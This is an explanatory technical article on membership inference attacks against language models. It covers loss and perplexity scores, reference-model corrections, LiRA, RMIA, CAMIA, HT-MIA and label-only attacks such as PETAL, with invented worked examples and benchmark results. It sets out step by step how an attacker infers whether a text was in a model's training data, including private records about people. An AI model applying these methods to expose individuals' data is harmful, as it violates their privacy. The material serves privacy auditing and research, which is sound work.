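# Confidence scores, hard labels and the decision threshold in membership inference against language models

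## Membership inference, scores and yes-or-no answers

A membership inference attack is a method for finding out whether a given piece of data was in a machine learning model's training data. Against a language model, the attack takes a text and some form of access to the model, called the *target model*, and returns a yes-or-no verdict. A text from the training data is a *member*, and any other text is a *non-member*. Nearly all of these attacks compute a number, the *membership score*, and compare it with a *threshold* to reach the verdict. Unlike the verdict, the score expresses a degree of confidence. Where the threshold is set can matter as much as the quality of the score.

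The word "attack" comes from computer security, but many people who run these attacks would not call themselves attackers. Privacy auditors use them to measure what a model leaks, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes them as by far the most common way to audit a machine learning model. The board of European data protection authorities, EDPB (2025), lists resistance to membership inference among the things to test when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. That claim matters because EU data protection law covers only personal data.

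Rights holders run the same test to learn whether a developer used their work. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used 34 copyrighted O'Reilly Media books to test whether OpenAI had trained its models on the paywalled parts. For GPT-4o, their test scored 82% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. For the much smaller GPT-4o Mini, they found no sign of the books. Evaluators worry about contamination, because a high mark on a benchmark means little if its questions were in the training data. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, treat copyrighted books and leaked test questions as two cases of one problem, which exists because developers seldom disclose what they trained on.

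An attacker can use membership inference to learn private facts about a person. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which someone who learns that a patient's record helped to train a model for a particular disease has probably learned that the patient has the disease. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that an attacker could tell from published statistics whether a database contained a specific person's genome. Shokri and colleagues applied it to classifiers, systems that sort a record into one of several classes and return a probability for each class. Their attacker trains "shadow models", which imitate the target but have training data the attacker knows, and uses their outputs to teach another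 model how members differ from non-members. Against classifiers that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had built from 10,000 retail records, the median accuracy was 94% and 74% respectively. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because language models train on vastly more data and usually pass over it about once, which leaves a much fainter trace.

### Token probabilities and perplexity

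A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Software generates text by picking the next token from that distribution. An attacker examining an existing text instead looks up the probability that the model gave, at each position, to the token that comes next.

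The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these numbers, as Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, set out. A product of this kind shrinks with every added token, so a long text would look improbable merely for being long. The usual remedy is to take the logarithm of each probability, average over the N tokens and flip the sign:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token N)]

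Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It measures how improbable the text is under the model, per token, so a lower perplexity means the text is more probable. The numbers below are invented for a model before and after training on the sentence "The ferry sank at noon", with each word treated as one token for simplicity.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
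| ferry | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| sank | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| at | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| noon | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.00001 | 0.00032 |
| Loss | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Perplexity | 10 | 5 |

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Training is meant to produce the fall from 10 to 5. The developer runs a batch of texts through the model, computes the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This makes the texts in the batch somewhat more probable under the model, which is why, as Carlini and colleagues put it, examples with lower loss are on average more likely to be members.

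Perplexity also depends on how predictable the text is. A stock legal disclaimer has low perplexity under any competent model, whether or not that copy was in the corpus, and a page of dense chemistry may still have high perplexity after the model has trained on it. Better scores try to correct for this difference between texts. The effect of training is also far smaller in practice than in the table, since in a single pass over the corpus each document makes only one small change to the model among a great many others.

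### The membership game

To measure how well an attack works, researchers turn the question into a game with a known answer. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, the other early paper on which the field still draws, gave it roughly this form:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some distribution of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
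3. On heads, the challenger picks a random item from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh item from the same distribution.
4. The attacker receives the item and access to the model, but not the result of the coin flip, and must answer "member" or "non-member".

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time. Yeom and colleagues rescale the chance of winning so that random guessing scores 0 and always winning scores 1, and call the result the *membership advantage*.

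They also proved that a model that does better on its training data than on new data always reveals something about membership. Suppose the loss has a maximum, and the attacker answers "non-member" with a probability equal to the loss divided by that maximum. The attacker's advantage is then exactly the model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on training data, divided by the maximum. For example, if a classifier is right on 99% of its training records and 90% of new ones, an attacker who says "member" whenever the classifier is right has an advantage of 0.09. Membership can also leak without such a gap. They constructed a training procedure whose models do about equally well on training data and new data but still reveal membership to anyone who holds a secret key.

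The words "from the same distribution" in step 3 are important. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that if every member began with the same stock phrase and no non-member did, an attacker could win nearly every round without using the model. The win would then be evidence about how the test was put together, not about what the model leaks. The fair coin is also artificial, because it makes half of the tested texts members. This is seldom true outside the laboratory, and it affects how far one can trust any single "member" answer.

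### From signal to answer

An attack on a real model has four steps. The attacker first collects a *signal*, which is whatever the target model returns for the text. For the ferry sentence, the signal is the column of five probabilities. The attacker then reduces the signal to one number, the *score*. A simple choice is the loss with its sign reversed, so that a higher score points towards membership. Next, the attacker sets a *threshold* and, finally, compares the score with it to get the *answer*. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) define the answer as 1, for member, if s(x; M) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise, where s is the score of the text x under the model M and λ is the threshold.

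The ferry sentence scores −2.30 before training and −1.61 after. With a threshold of −2, the attack correctly labels it a non-member before training and a member after. With the same scores, the attack labels it a member both times if the threshold is −2.5, and a non-member both times if the threshold is −1.5.

Papers differ in how their scores and answers indicate membership. Wang and colleagues count a text as a member when its score falls *below* the threshold, and in the game of Yeom and colleagues the answer 0 stands for "member". These differences are only a matter of convention, but they make results easy to misread.

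Any score can be turned into a yes-or-no answer by applying a threshold, as Rossi and colleagues note, but the score cannot be recovered from the answer. Someone who has only the answer "member" cannot tell how far the text's score was from the threshold, or whether a stricter threshold would have changed the answer. Researchers therefore like to work with scores, and they can often avoid choosing a threshold altogether. Shi and colleagues do so explicitly in their 2023 benchmark tests, where they report a summary figure that covers all thresholds. When the same paper turns to actual copyrighted books, it has to fix a threshold. A publisher who wants to know about one book needs a yes-or-no answer, which requires a threshold.

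### Two meanings of "hard label"

The literature uses "hard label" and similar terms for two different things. The first is a target model's output without confidence values. The classifiers in Shokri and colleagues' experiments return a vector of confidence values, and the predicted label is the class with the highest value. Other classifiers return only the label, much as some language model services return generated text without token probabilities. The second is an attack's yes-or-no answer. Carlini and colleagues contrast an attack that outputs a "hard prediction" with one that outputs a continuous confidence score. It is clearer to use *hard label* only for the attack's yes-or-no answer, and to use *label-only access* when the attacker gets only generated text.

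The two can occur in any combination. In the table, the attacker with label-only access prompted the model 20 times with "The ferry" and counted how often it continued with "sank at noon". These counts are also invented.

| | The attack returns a score | The attack returns only yes or no (a hard label) |
|---|---|---|
| **The target model reveals token probabilities** | −1.61, the average log-probability of the sentence | "Member", since −1.61 is above a threshold of −2 |
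| **The target model returns only text (label-only access)** | 14 exact continuations out of 20 | "Member", since 14 is above a threshold of 10 |

An attacker with label-only access can therefore still produce a score, though a good one is harder to get. Conversely, an auditor with full access to the probabilities may publish only a list of names.

The common terms for access also vary in meaning between papers. For Shi and colleagues in 2023, "black-box" access includes token probabilities. *OLMo-Detect* calls that same access "grey-box", while Wu and Cao use "gray-box" for an attacker who also knows part of the training data. It is therefore safest to check whether the attacker in each paper gets probabilities.

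### Error rates and two benchmarks

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and the attack labels 300 of the members and 50 of the non-members as members. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, here 30%. The *false negative rate* is the share of members that it misses, here 70%. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members, here 5%. Some papers use terms from statistical testing. For example, *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) uses "power" for the TPR and "error" for the FPR. Yeom and colleagues define membership advantage as the TPR minus the FPR, here 0.25, which corresponds to winning the coin-flip game 62.5% of the time.

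These rates depend on the threshold. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the *AUC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with a tie counting as half. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the TPR at a very low FPR, because much of the AUC comes from thresholds with more false positives than any user would accept.

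WikiMIA, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of two benchmarks used often in work on language models. Its members are 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are 394 event pages created after the start of 2023. Any model trained on Wikipedia between those dates can serve as the target, but old and new pages also differ in wording, which an attack can exploit.

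*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIMIR, which takes its members from the training part of the Pile, a large public text corpus, and its non-members from the part held out for testing. MIMIR's main targets are the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. Its weakness is that the held-out documents share many phrases with the training documents.

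Reported scores are higher on WikiMIA than on MIMIR. On WikiMIA, Shi and colleagues' best method had an average AUC of 0.72. On MIMIR, Duan and colleagues found that five attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters had AUCs below 0.6 on every kind of text except GitHub code. Later studies with more careful controls report AUCs between these figures or lower. *OLMo-Detect* reports a best average of 0.68 among 18 attacks, and in *CheckMIABench* none of the six attacks on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters did significantly better than 0.5.

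Attacks that use more compute work better, up to a point. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of their own to learn how texts score when they are in the training data and when they are not. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 when a model was trained with one pass over a training set of standard size for that model. Repeating the training text raised the AUC. For a model of 44 million parameters, one pass over the full training set gave an AUC of 0.620, and two passes over half of it gave 0.744, with the same total amount of training text.

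## Scores computed from a language model's probabilities

Perplexity is the simplest score for an attacker who sees token probabilities, and its main weakness is that some texts are easy for any model. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of this weakness in an image classifier they trained, which was right on 92% of new images. They ranked members and non-members together by loss. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which an attacker would most confidently call members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. An attacker using a single cut-off on the loss could therefore rule some images out of the training data but could not reliably identify any that were in it.

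Language models have the same problem, and most other scores are attempts to subtract a text's difficulty and keep the trace of training.

### The standard corrections before 2025

In the table, L(x) is the target model's loss on the text x, and log p is the log-probability of a single token. Every score is written so that a higher value points towards membership, which means several formulas have the opposite sign in the original papers.

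| Score | Formula | What the attacker needs besides the text's token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −L(x) | Nothing |
| Zlib ratio | −L(x) / compressed size of x | A compression program |
| Reference difference | L_ref(x) − L(x) | A second model, which gives the loss L_ref(x) |
| Neighbourhood | average L(neighbours of x) − L(x) | Many more runs of the target model |
| Min-K% Prob | average log p over the k% least likely tokens | Nothing |
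| Min-K%++ | the same average, with (log p − μ)/σ in place of log p | The probability of every possible token at each position |

Perplexity needs no row of its own, since it puts texts in the same order as the loss.

Zlib is a compression program that replaces repeated strings with short pointers to their earlier occurrences. A page that repeats one sentence fifty times has a low loss, but it also compresses to a very small size, so dividing the compressed size by the loss removes much of the advantage that repetition gives. The correction does not help with texts that are easy to predict for other reasons. The opening of a famous speech compresses no better than an obscure passage of the same length, but a model trained on other copies of the speech will predict it far more easily. Longer texts also score higher simply because they are longer, since the loss is an average per token while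 the compressed size grows with the text.

The reference difference accounts for a text's difficulty more directly. The attacker computes the text's loss under a second model that did not train on it, then subtracts the target's loss. With the model before training as the reference, the ferry sentence scores 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69. A legal disclaimer that neither model trained on might have a loss of 0.90 under both, and so score 0. By loss alone, the disclaimer would have looked more like a member than the ferry sentence.

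A suitable reference model is hard to find, since it should resemble the target and have trained on similar but separate data. Chang, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, observe that outsiders seldom know enough about a developer's data to collect a matching set, and that pre-training a large model on it would be extremely expensive. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, attacked the Pythia models with a reference that needs almost no training, a 160-million-parameter Pythia saved after its first training step. The average AUC on the MIMIR benchmark was between 0.516 and 0.534 for four target models, never more than 0.002 away from the AUC of the plain loss. The difference is small because a model that has taken one training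 step gives nearly the same tiny probability to every token, and subtracting nearly the same number from every score hardly changes the ranking.

In 2023, Mattern and colleagues proposed an attack that does not need a second model. The attacker writes slightly altered "neighbours" of the text, such as "The ferry sank at dawn" and "The boat sank at noon", and computes the target model's average loss on them. The neighbours are about as difficult as the original, so if the original is much more probable than they are, the model was probably trained on it. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, put the computation at about 101 runs of the model per text. A reference difference takes only one run of each of two models.

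Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text. In most texts, many tokens are easy to predict whether or not the text is a member, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal. Shi and colleagues reasoned that a non-member is likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that a member is less likely to. With k at 40%, the score uses two of the ferry sentence's five tokens. Before training these are "ferry" and "sank", with an average log-probability of −3.45. After training they are "ferry" and "The", with an average of −2.41. Training raises the score by 1.04, compared with 0.69 for the average over the whole sentence.

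Min-K% Prob does not account for the fact that a rare word is improbable under any model. Min-K%++, by Zhang and colleagues, compares each token with the alternatives at the same position. It takes the token's log-probability, subtracts the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary (μ), and divides by the standard deviation (σ), with both statistics weighted by the model's own probabilities. For example, the actual next token might have a probability of 0.09 at two positions. At the first, the model spreads the rest over six other tokens, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. At the second, it puts 0.90 on one other token and 0.01 on another. The actual token's log-probability is −2.41 at both positions, but the normalised value is about −1.2 at the first, where the probability is spread out, and −2.6 at the second, where it is concentrated on a different token.

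Tao and Shokri object that scores of this type detect non-members rather than members. A very improbable token is good evidence that a text is new to the model, but the absence of such tokens is weak evidence that the model trained on it. In their tests on MIMIR, averaging over the hardest tokens gave a higher AUC than averaging over all tokens, but usually a lower TPR at a low FPR, where an attacker has to be confident about members.

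None of the corrections helps much with models trained for about one pass over their data. Tao and Shokri tested eight scores on Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using MIMIR texts filtered to remove non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. Averaged over seven kinds of text, every AUC was between 0.51 and 0.55. GitHub code was the exception, as it was for Duan and colleagues, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.72.

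### Recent scores

Newer methods mostly look at individual tokens before reducing a text to one number. CAMIA, which Chang and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, is based on the observation that context can make a token easy to predict. *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a summary from Brave, the browser company where most of them did the work, gives an example. If a passage has already mentioned Harry Potter, any model will predict "Potter" after the next "Harry", so a low loss there is little evidence of membership. If only "Harry" comes before the prediction, a confident prediction of "Potter" is better evidence that the model trained on the text.

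CAMIA computes several signals from the sequence of token losses and combines them. One is the loss divided by *token diversity*, the number of different tokens as a share of all tokens, which penalises repetitive texts much as zlib does. Another is the average loss over the opening part of the text, because members and non-members differ visibly over the first 100 tokens and hardly at all over the last 100. A third is how fast the loss falls through the text, because a member is thought to become familiar to the model more quickly. CAMIA also uses fluctuations and outliers in the losses, which can arise from the text itself. Chang and colleagues show a member whose loss jumps where the text switches from English to Bulgarian.

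They report large gains. On GitHub code, with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, dividing by token diversity raised the TPR from 45.9% to 69.8% at an FPR of 1%. The full attack on the 70-million-parameter Pythia had a TPR of 23.4% at the same FPR, against 6.7% for the loss and 12.2% for Min-K%. It is doubtful how far these gains carry over to other tests. For arXiv papers and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, Brave reports a TPR of 20.1% for earlier attacks and 32.0% for CAMIA. Tao and Shokri tested eight scores, not including CAMIA, on arXiv papers from MIMIR with a Pythia of the same size, and none had a TPR above 1.2% at an FPR of 1%. The baselines are so far apart that the two set-ups must differ in some important way.

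Tao and Shokri's own method, InfoRMIA, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is a revision of the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. RMIA first computes a ratio for the text x: its probability under the target, divided by its average probability under the reference models. It then computes the same ratio for each text z in a "population" of other texts from the same source. The score is the share of population texts that x beats by at least a factor γ, which the attacker chooses:

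RMIA(x) = share of z for which ratio(x) / ratio(z) ≥ γ

With 100 population texts, this score can take only 101 values, and many non-members may share the top one. InfoRMIA replaces the count with a continuous quantity:

InfoRMIA(x) = log ratio(x) − weighted average of log ratio(z)

Tao and Shokri tested both on a GPT-2 model after *fine-tuning*, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, here news articles. With four reference models and 1,000 population texts, the AUC was 0.878 for InfoRMIA and 0.877 for RMIA, but at an FPR of 0.1%, InfoRMIA found 12.0% of members and RMIA found 1.6%. Almost all of InfoRMIA's improvement comes from how it ranks the highest-scoring texts. When the attacker tests many texts against one model, the second term of the formula is the same for all of them, so the ranking depends only on log ratio(x), which is closely related to the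 older reference difference.

Jawad, Xiao and Wu combine the reference model with the idea behind Min-K%. In HT-MIA, which Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, published in January 2026, the attacker takes the K tokens that the target finds least likely and counts those to which the target gives a higher probability than the reference does:

HT-MIA(x) = (number of these K tokens with p_target > p_ref) / K

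HT-MIA attacks fine-tuned models, for which the same model before fine-tuning is a natural reference. On a set of synthetic clinical notes, with Llama-3.2-1B as the target, HT-MIA had an AUC of 0.735. The best of seven other attacks, a likelihood ratio over the whole text, had an AUC of 0.675. At an FPR of 1%, HT-MIA found 8.2% of members and the whole-text ratio found 2.7%. HT-MIA had the best AUC on three of the four datasets, and the whole-text ratio was better on the fourth, a set of film reviews.

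Ilić and colleagues use the same reference but look only at positions where the target's top prediction is wrong. Their attack, EZ-MIA, measures how much the correct token's log-probability has changed at each of these positions since before fine-tuning. Its score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. On GPT-2 fine-tuned with Wikipedia text, the attack found 66.3% of members at an FPR of 1%, against 17.5% for the strongest earlier method. The fine-tuning method mattered as much as the attack. For GPT-2 and a set of news articles, the TPR fell from 82.6% to 1.5% when they replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

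An earlier version of a pre-trained model may not be available to serve as a reference, so *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a reference from the target itself. The method rescales the target's probabilities with a "temperature", a number that flattens each distribution when above 1 and sharpens it when below 1. A flattened distribution imitates an undertrained model. If the target gives a text clearly higher probabilities than its flattened version does, the method treats this as evidence that the text was in the training data.

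### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack of Carlini and colleagues, applies the idea of a reference model more thoroughly than any of these. A reference difference shows how much easier a text is for the target than for one other model. LiRA estimates how the loss on this particular text varies across many models that trained on it, and across many that did not. The attack has five steps:

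1. The attacker collects texts of the same kind as the target's training data, including the text in question.
2. The attacker trains many reference models in the way the developer trained the target, each on a random half of the collection. About half of the models have then trained on any given text (the "in" models), and the others have not (the "out" models).
3. For the text in question, the attacker computes the loss under every reference model, which gives two groups of numbers.
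4. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group by computing its mean and variance.
5. The attacker computes the target's loss on the text, and divides its probability density under the "in" distribution by its density under the "out" distribution.

LiRA(x) = density of L(x) among "in" models / density of L(x) among "out" models

Suppose the losses on the ferry sentence have a mean of 1.70 for the "in" models and 2.30 for the "out" models, with a standard deviation of 0.40 in both groups. The target's loss of 1.61 is then about 4.3 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. For a plainer sentence, the two means might be 1.60 and 1.65. The same loss would then give a ratio of about 1, which is no evidence either way. In effect, LiRA gives every text its own threshold on the loss.

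The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies using the ratio, because it shows that comparing the likelihood ratio with a threshold gives the highest possible TPR at any given FPR. The lemma strictly applies to the ratio for the whole trained model, which nobody can compute, so Carlini and colleagues use the ratio for a single number, the loss. They also assume normal distributions, a further approximation that, by their count, let them match an earlier attack while training 400 times fewer models. For classifiers, they convert the probability p of the correct class to log(p/(1−p)), because raw probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and do not follow a normal distribution.

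Carlini and colleagues call this version *online* because the attacker must train new models after learning which text to test. In the *offline* version, the attacker trains only "out" models, in advance, and measures how unusual the target's result would be for a non-member. The score is the share of the fitted "out" distribution that is worse than the target's result. For the ferry sentence, about 96% of that distribution lies above a loss of 1.61, so the score is 0.96. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the offline attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% below that of the online attack.

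"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" also tested LiRA on a small GPT-2 trained for 20 epochs on Wikipedia sentences. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's online version found 1.4% of members, and thresholding the plain loss found 0.1%. This model was a much easier target than a large pre-trained one.

### LiRA on larger language models

Whether LiRA works on models trained in the ordinary way was an open question until Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of reference models. The NeurIPS version of their study, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, reports results for GPT-2-type models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model made one pass, or *epoch*, over training data from C4, a large corpus of web pages. The data contained about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard amount. The attacker had 128 reference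 models for each target.

| Parameters of the target model | AUC of LiRA after one epoch |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

All of these AUCs are better than guessing, but they neither rise nor fall steadily with model size, so they don't reliably predict the AUC for the much larger models that companies now offer. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, however, the larger models leaked more. Adding reference models helped only up to a point, as going from 128 to 256 "in" models improved the AUC by 0.2%.

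Training for more epochs had a much larger effect. The AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. (The starting figure is lower than in the table because of a different learning rate and chance variation between runs.) With a training set of only about 500,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and after 13 epochs LiRA separated members from non-members almost perfectly. This helps to explain why reported results are so much better for attacks on fine-tuned models, which are often trained for several epochs on a small dataset, than for attacks on pre-trained ones.

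Within a single epoch, texts used late in training were easier to identify than those used early, probably because later updates partly overwrite the effect of earlier ones. Longer texts were also easier to identify. Removing duplicates from C4 made little difference, changing the AUC from 0.683 to 0.680.

Hayes and colleagues regard these AUCs as an upper bound on what attacks with fewer resources could achieve in the same setting. LiRA's attacker knows the training recipe, has data from the same source and can train 128 models, which no outsider could do for a commercial system. Even so, only 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model were members, in a test where half of all texts were members. The AUC also doesn't show how often the decision on a single text changes when the developer trains the same model again. RMIA did better than LiRA with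 four "in" models (AUC 0.643 against 0.594), but LiRA did better with 64 (0.678 against 0.658).

### What the numbers measure

The methods give very different numbers for the same sentence and model. All the values below are for the ferry sentence after training and use the invented probabilities and distributions from the examples above.

| Score | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, sign reversed | Average log-probability per token | −1.61 |
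| Reference difference | Difference in average log-probability per token | 0.69 |
| Min-K% Prob, k = 40% | Average log-probability of the two least likely tokens | −2.41 |
| HT-MIA, K = 2 | Share of the two least likely tokens that became more probable | 0.5 |
| LiRA, online | Ratio of two densities | 4.3 |
| LiRA, offline | Share of the "out" distribution | 0.96 |

Other scores use different units. Min-K%++ is measured in standard deviations, and EZ-MIA is a ratio that equals 1 when upward and downward moves balance. A score of 0.5 is ordinary for HT-MIA, which ranges from 0 to 1, but impossible for the reversed loss, which is never above 0. A threshold of 0 on the reference difference separates texts to which the target model assigns a higher probability than the reference model does from texts to which it assigns a lower one. The same threshold on the reversed loss would classify almost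 every text as a non-member. The direction of the score can also differ. Tao and Shokri note that in MIMIR's code, a higher score means that a text is less likely to be a member.

None of these scores is a probability of membership, though some look like one. An offline LiRA score of 0.96 means that about 4% of models not trained on the sentence would give it as low a loss as the target model does. The online ratio of 4.3 comes closest to a direct measure of evidence, but its accuracy depends on the two fitted distributions, and converting it to a probability also requires the base rate.

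Even scores from the same method can be hard to compare, since texts differ in difficulty and a stronger model assigns higher probabilities to most texts without having trained on them. Researchers therefore compare methods by AUC or by TPR at a fixed FPR. Both depend only on how a method ranks the texts, so taking the logarithm of every LiRA ratio or multiplying every loss by ten doesn't change them.

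## Scores computed from generated text alone

Every score described so far needs the probability that the target model gives to each token of the text, and many commercial services do not supply it. He, Li and colleagues observe in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) that OpenAI typically withholds the full probabilities or returns them only for the few most likely tokens at each position. Access can also differ between models from the same company. When Yi and Li ran the experiments for *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (January 2026), users of GPT-5-Chat could see how it split its input and output into tokens, and users of GPT-4.1-mini could also see the log-probabilities of the tokens it generated.

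Log-probabilities of generated tokens can help an attacker, but their use is limited because they cover only the words the model generated, and the attacker wants the probability of words somebody else wrote. After "The", for example, the service might return a probability of 0.20 for the generated word "boat" and no figure for "ferry". Yi and Li's attack on GPT-4.1-mini had an AUC of 0.853 from text alone, 0.870 with token boundaries added, and 0.937 with log-probabilities added as well.

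With label-only access, an attacker computes the score by querying the model many times and measuring how closely its output matches the text being tested.

### Label-only attacks on classifiers

The first attacks of this kind date from 2021, when Choquette-Choo and colleagues, and separately Li and Zhang, attacked classifiers that return only a predicted class. Training tends to leave the training examples further than other examples from the boundary where the predicted class changes. An attacker can estimate that distance without seeing a probability, for example by altering a photograph in small steps until the predicted label changes from "cat" to "dog". The size of the smallest alteration that changes the label is the membership score, and a larger one points towards a member. According to He and colleagues, the attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues worked as well on classifiers as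 attacks that use probabilities.

Tang and colleagues adapted the idea to fine-tuned language models in 2023. Their attacker takes the opening of a text, makes several altered copies of it, and asks the model to continue each one. The score depends on how similar the continuations are to the rest of the original text. He and colleagues tested three kinds of alteration on pre-trained models: swapping neighbouring words, translating the passage into another language and back, and replacing 15% of the words with another model's guesses. Against Pythia-6.9B on the WikiMIA benchmark, the AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.51. On MIMIR, the average AUCs over seven kinds of text were between 0.52 and 0.55, and only GitHub code did much better (0.71 to 0.78).

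He and colleagues offer two reasons for the failure. A pre-trained model processes each text only once or a few times, so its predictions are hardly more stable on members than on non-members. Changing a whole word is also too large a change to detect such a small difference, and smaller changes would require access to the vectors that represent words inside the model, which an outsider does not have. Measuring the smallest change that alters the output, as is done with image classifiers, does not help either. A photograph of a cat keeps its label through many small changes, but changing one token of a prompt can change the next generated token whether or not the text is a member.

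More training on the text does not always make the method work. He et al. also attacked two fine-tuned models that others had posted online. On the first, the three alterations gave AUCs of 0.54 to 0.65, compared with 0.86 for perplexity. On the second, they gave 0.49 to 0.50, compared with 0.75 for perplexity.

### PETAL: estimating perplexity one token at a time

He and colleagues' own attack, PETAL, reconstructs an approximate perplexity from generated tokens. If the model writes "boat" where the text has "ferry", it probably also gave "ferry" a fairly high probability. If it writes "minister", it probably did not. PETAL uses a small separate model to turn each token into a vector, and measures the similarity of two tokens by comparing their vectors. The attack has five steps:

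1. The attacker chooses an open model whose probabilities they can see, called the surrogate. He and colleagues mostly used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.
2. At each position in the text, the attacker gives the surrogate all the preceding tokens and lets it generate one token. They record the similarity between that token and the true one, and the log-probability that the surrogate gave to the true one.
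3. The attacker fits a straight line through these pairs: log p ≈ β × similarity + α.
4. The attacker gives the target model the same openings, again lets it generate one token each time, and computes the similarities.
5. The line converts each similarity into an estimated log-probability. The attacker averages these, computes the perplexity, and answers "member" if it is below a threshold.

In the following invented example, the line is log p = 5 × similarity − 5.5.

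| Opening given to the target | True next token | Generated token | Similarity | Estimated log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | ferry | boat | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| The ferry | sank | sank | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| The ferry sank | at | in | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| The ferry sank at | noon | midnight | 0.6 | −2.5 |

The average is −2.0, so the estimated perplexity is about 7.4. With the probabilities given earlier for the trained model, the true perplexity over these four tokens is 5.

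PETAL generates only one token per query because errors build up in longer output. If the model continues "The" with "dog", the rest of its output will be about the dog, and comparing it with the original sentence will no longer be useful. He et al. tested this by estimating the probability of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens per query. The AUC gradually fell as the number rose, except on arXiv papers.

The attack also depends on similarity rising with probability. Within WikiMIA texts, the correlation between similarity and log-probability averaged 0.765. The slope of the line relating them was between 3.47 and 3.83 for four open models of different ages and designs, which is why a surrogate can be used in place of a target that it does not much resemble.

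| Attack on Pythia-6.9B | Access | AUC on WikiMIA | TPR at 1% FPR on WikiMIA | Average AUC on MIMIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.64 | 6.2% | 0.70 |
| PETAL | Text only | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.67 |
| Replacing words | Text only | 0.49 | 0.3% | 0.54 |
| Swapping words | Text only | 0.50 | 0.3% | 0.55 |
| Translating and back | Text only | 0.51 | 1.0% | 0.55 |

PETAL performs almost as well as perplexity, but perplexity is itself a weak score for pre-trained models. PETAL's AUC also varied widely around its MIMIR average. It was 0.87 on GitHub code and 0.85 on mathematics problems, but 0.54 on general web pages. On arXiv papers, PETAL's AUC was lower than perplexity's (0.58 versus 0.66), perhaps because GPT-2 XL handles mathematical typesetting code badly.

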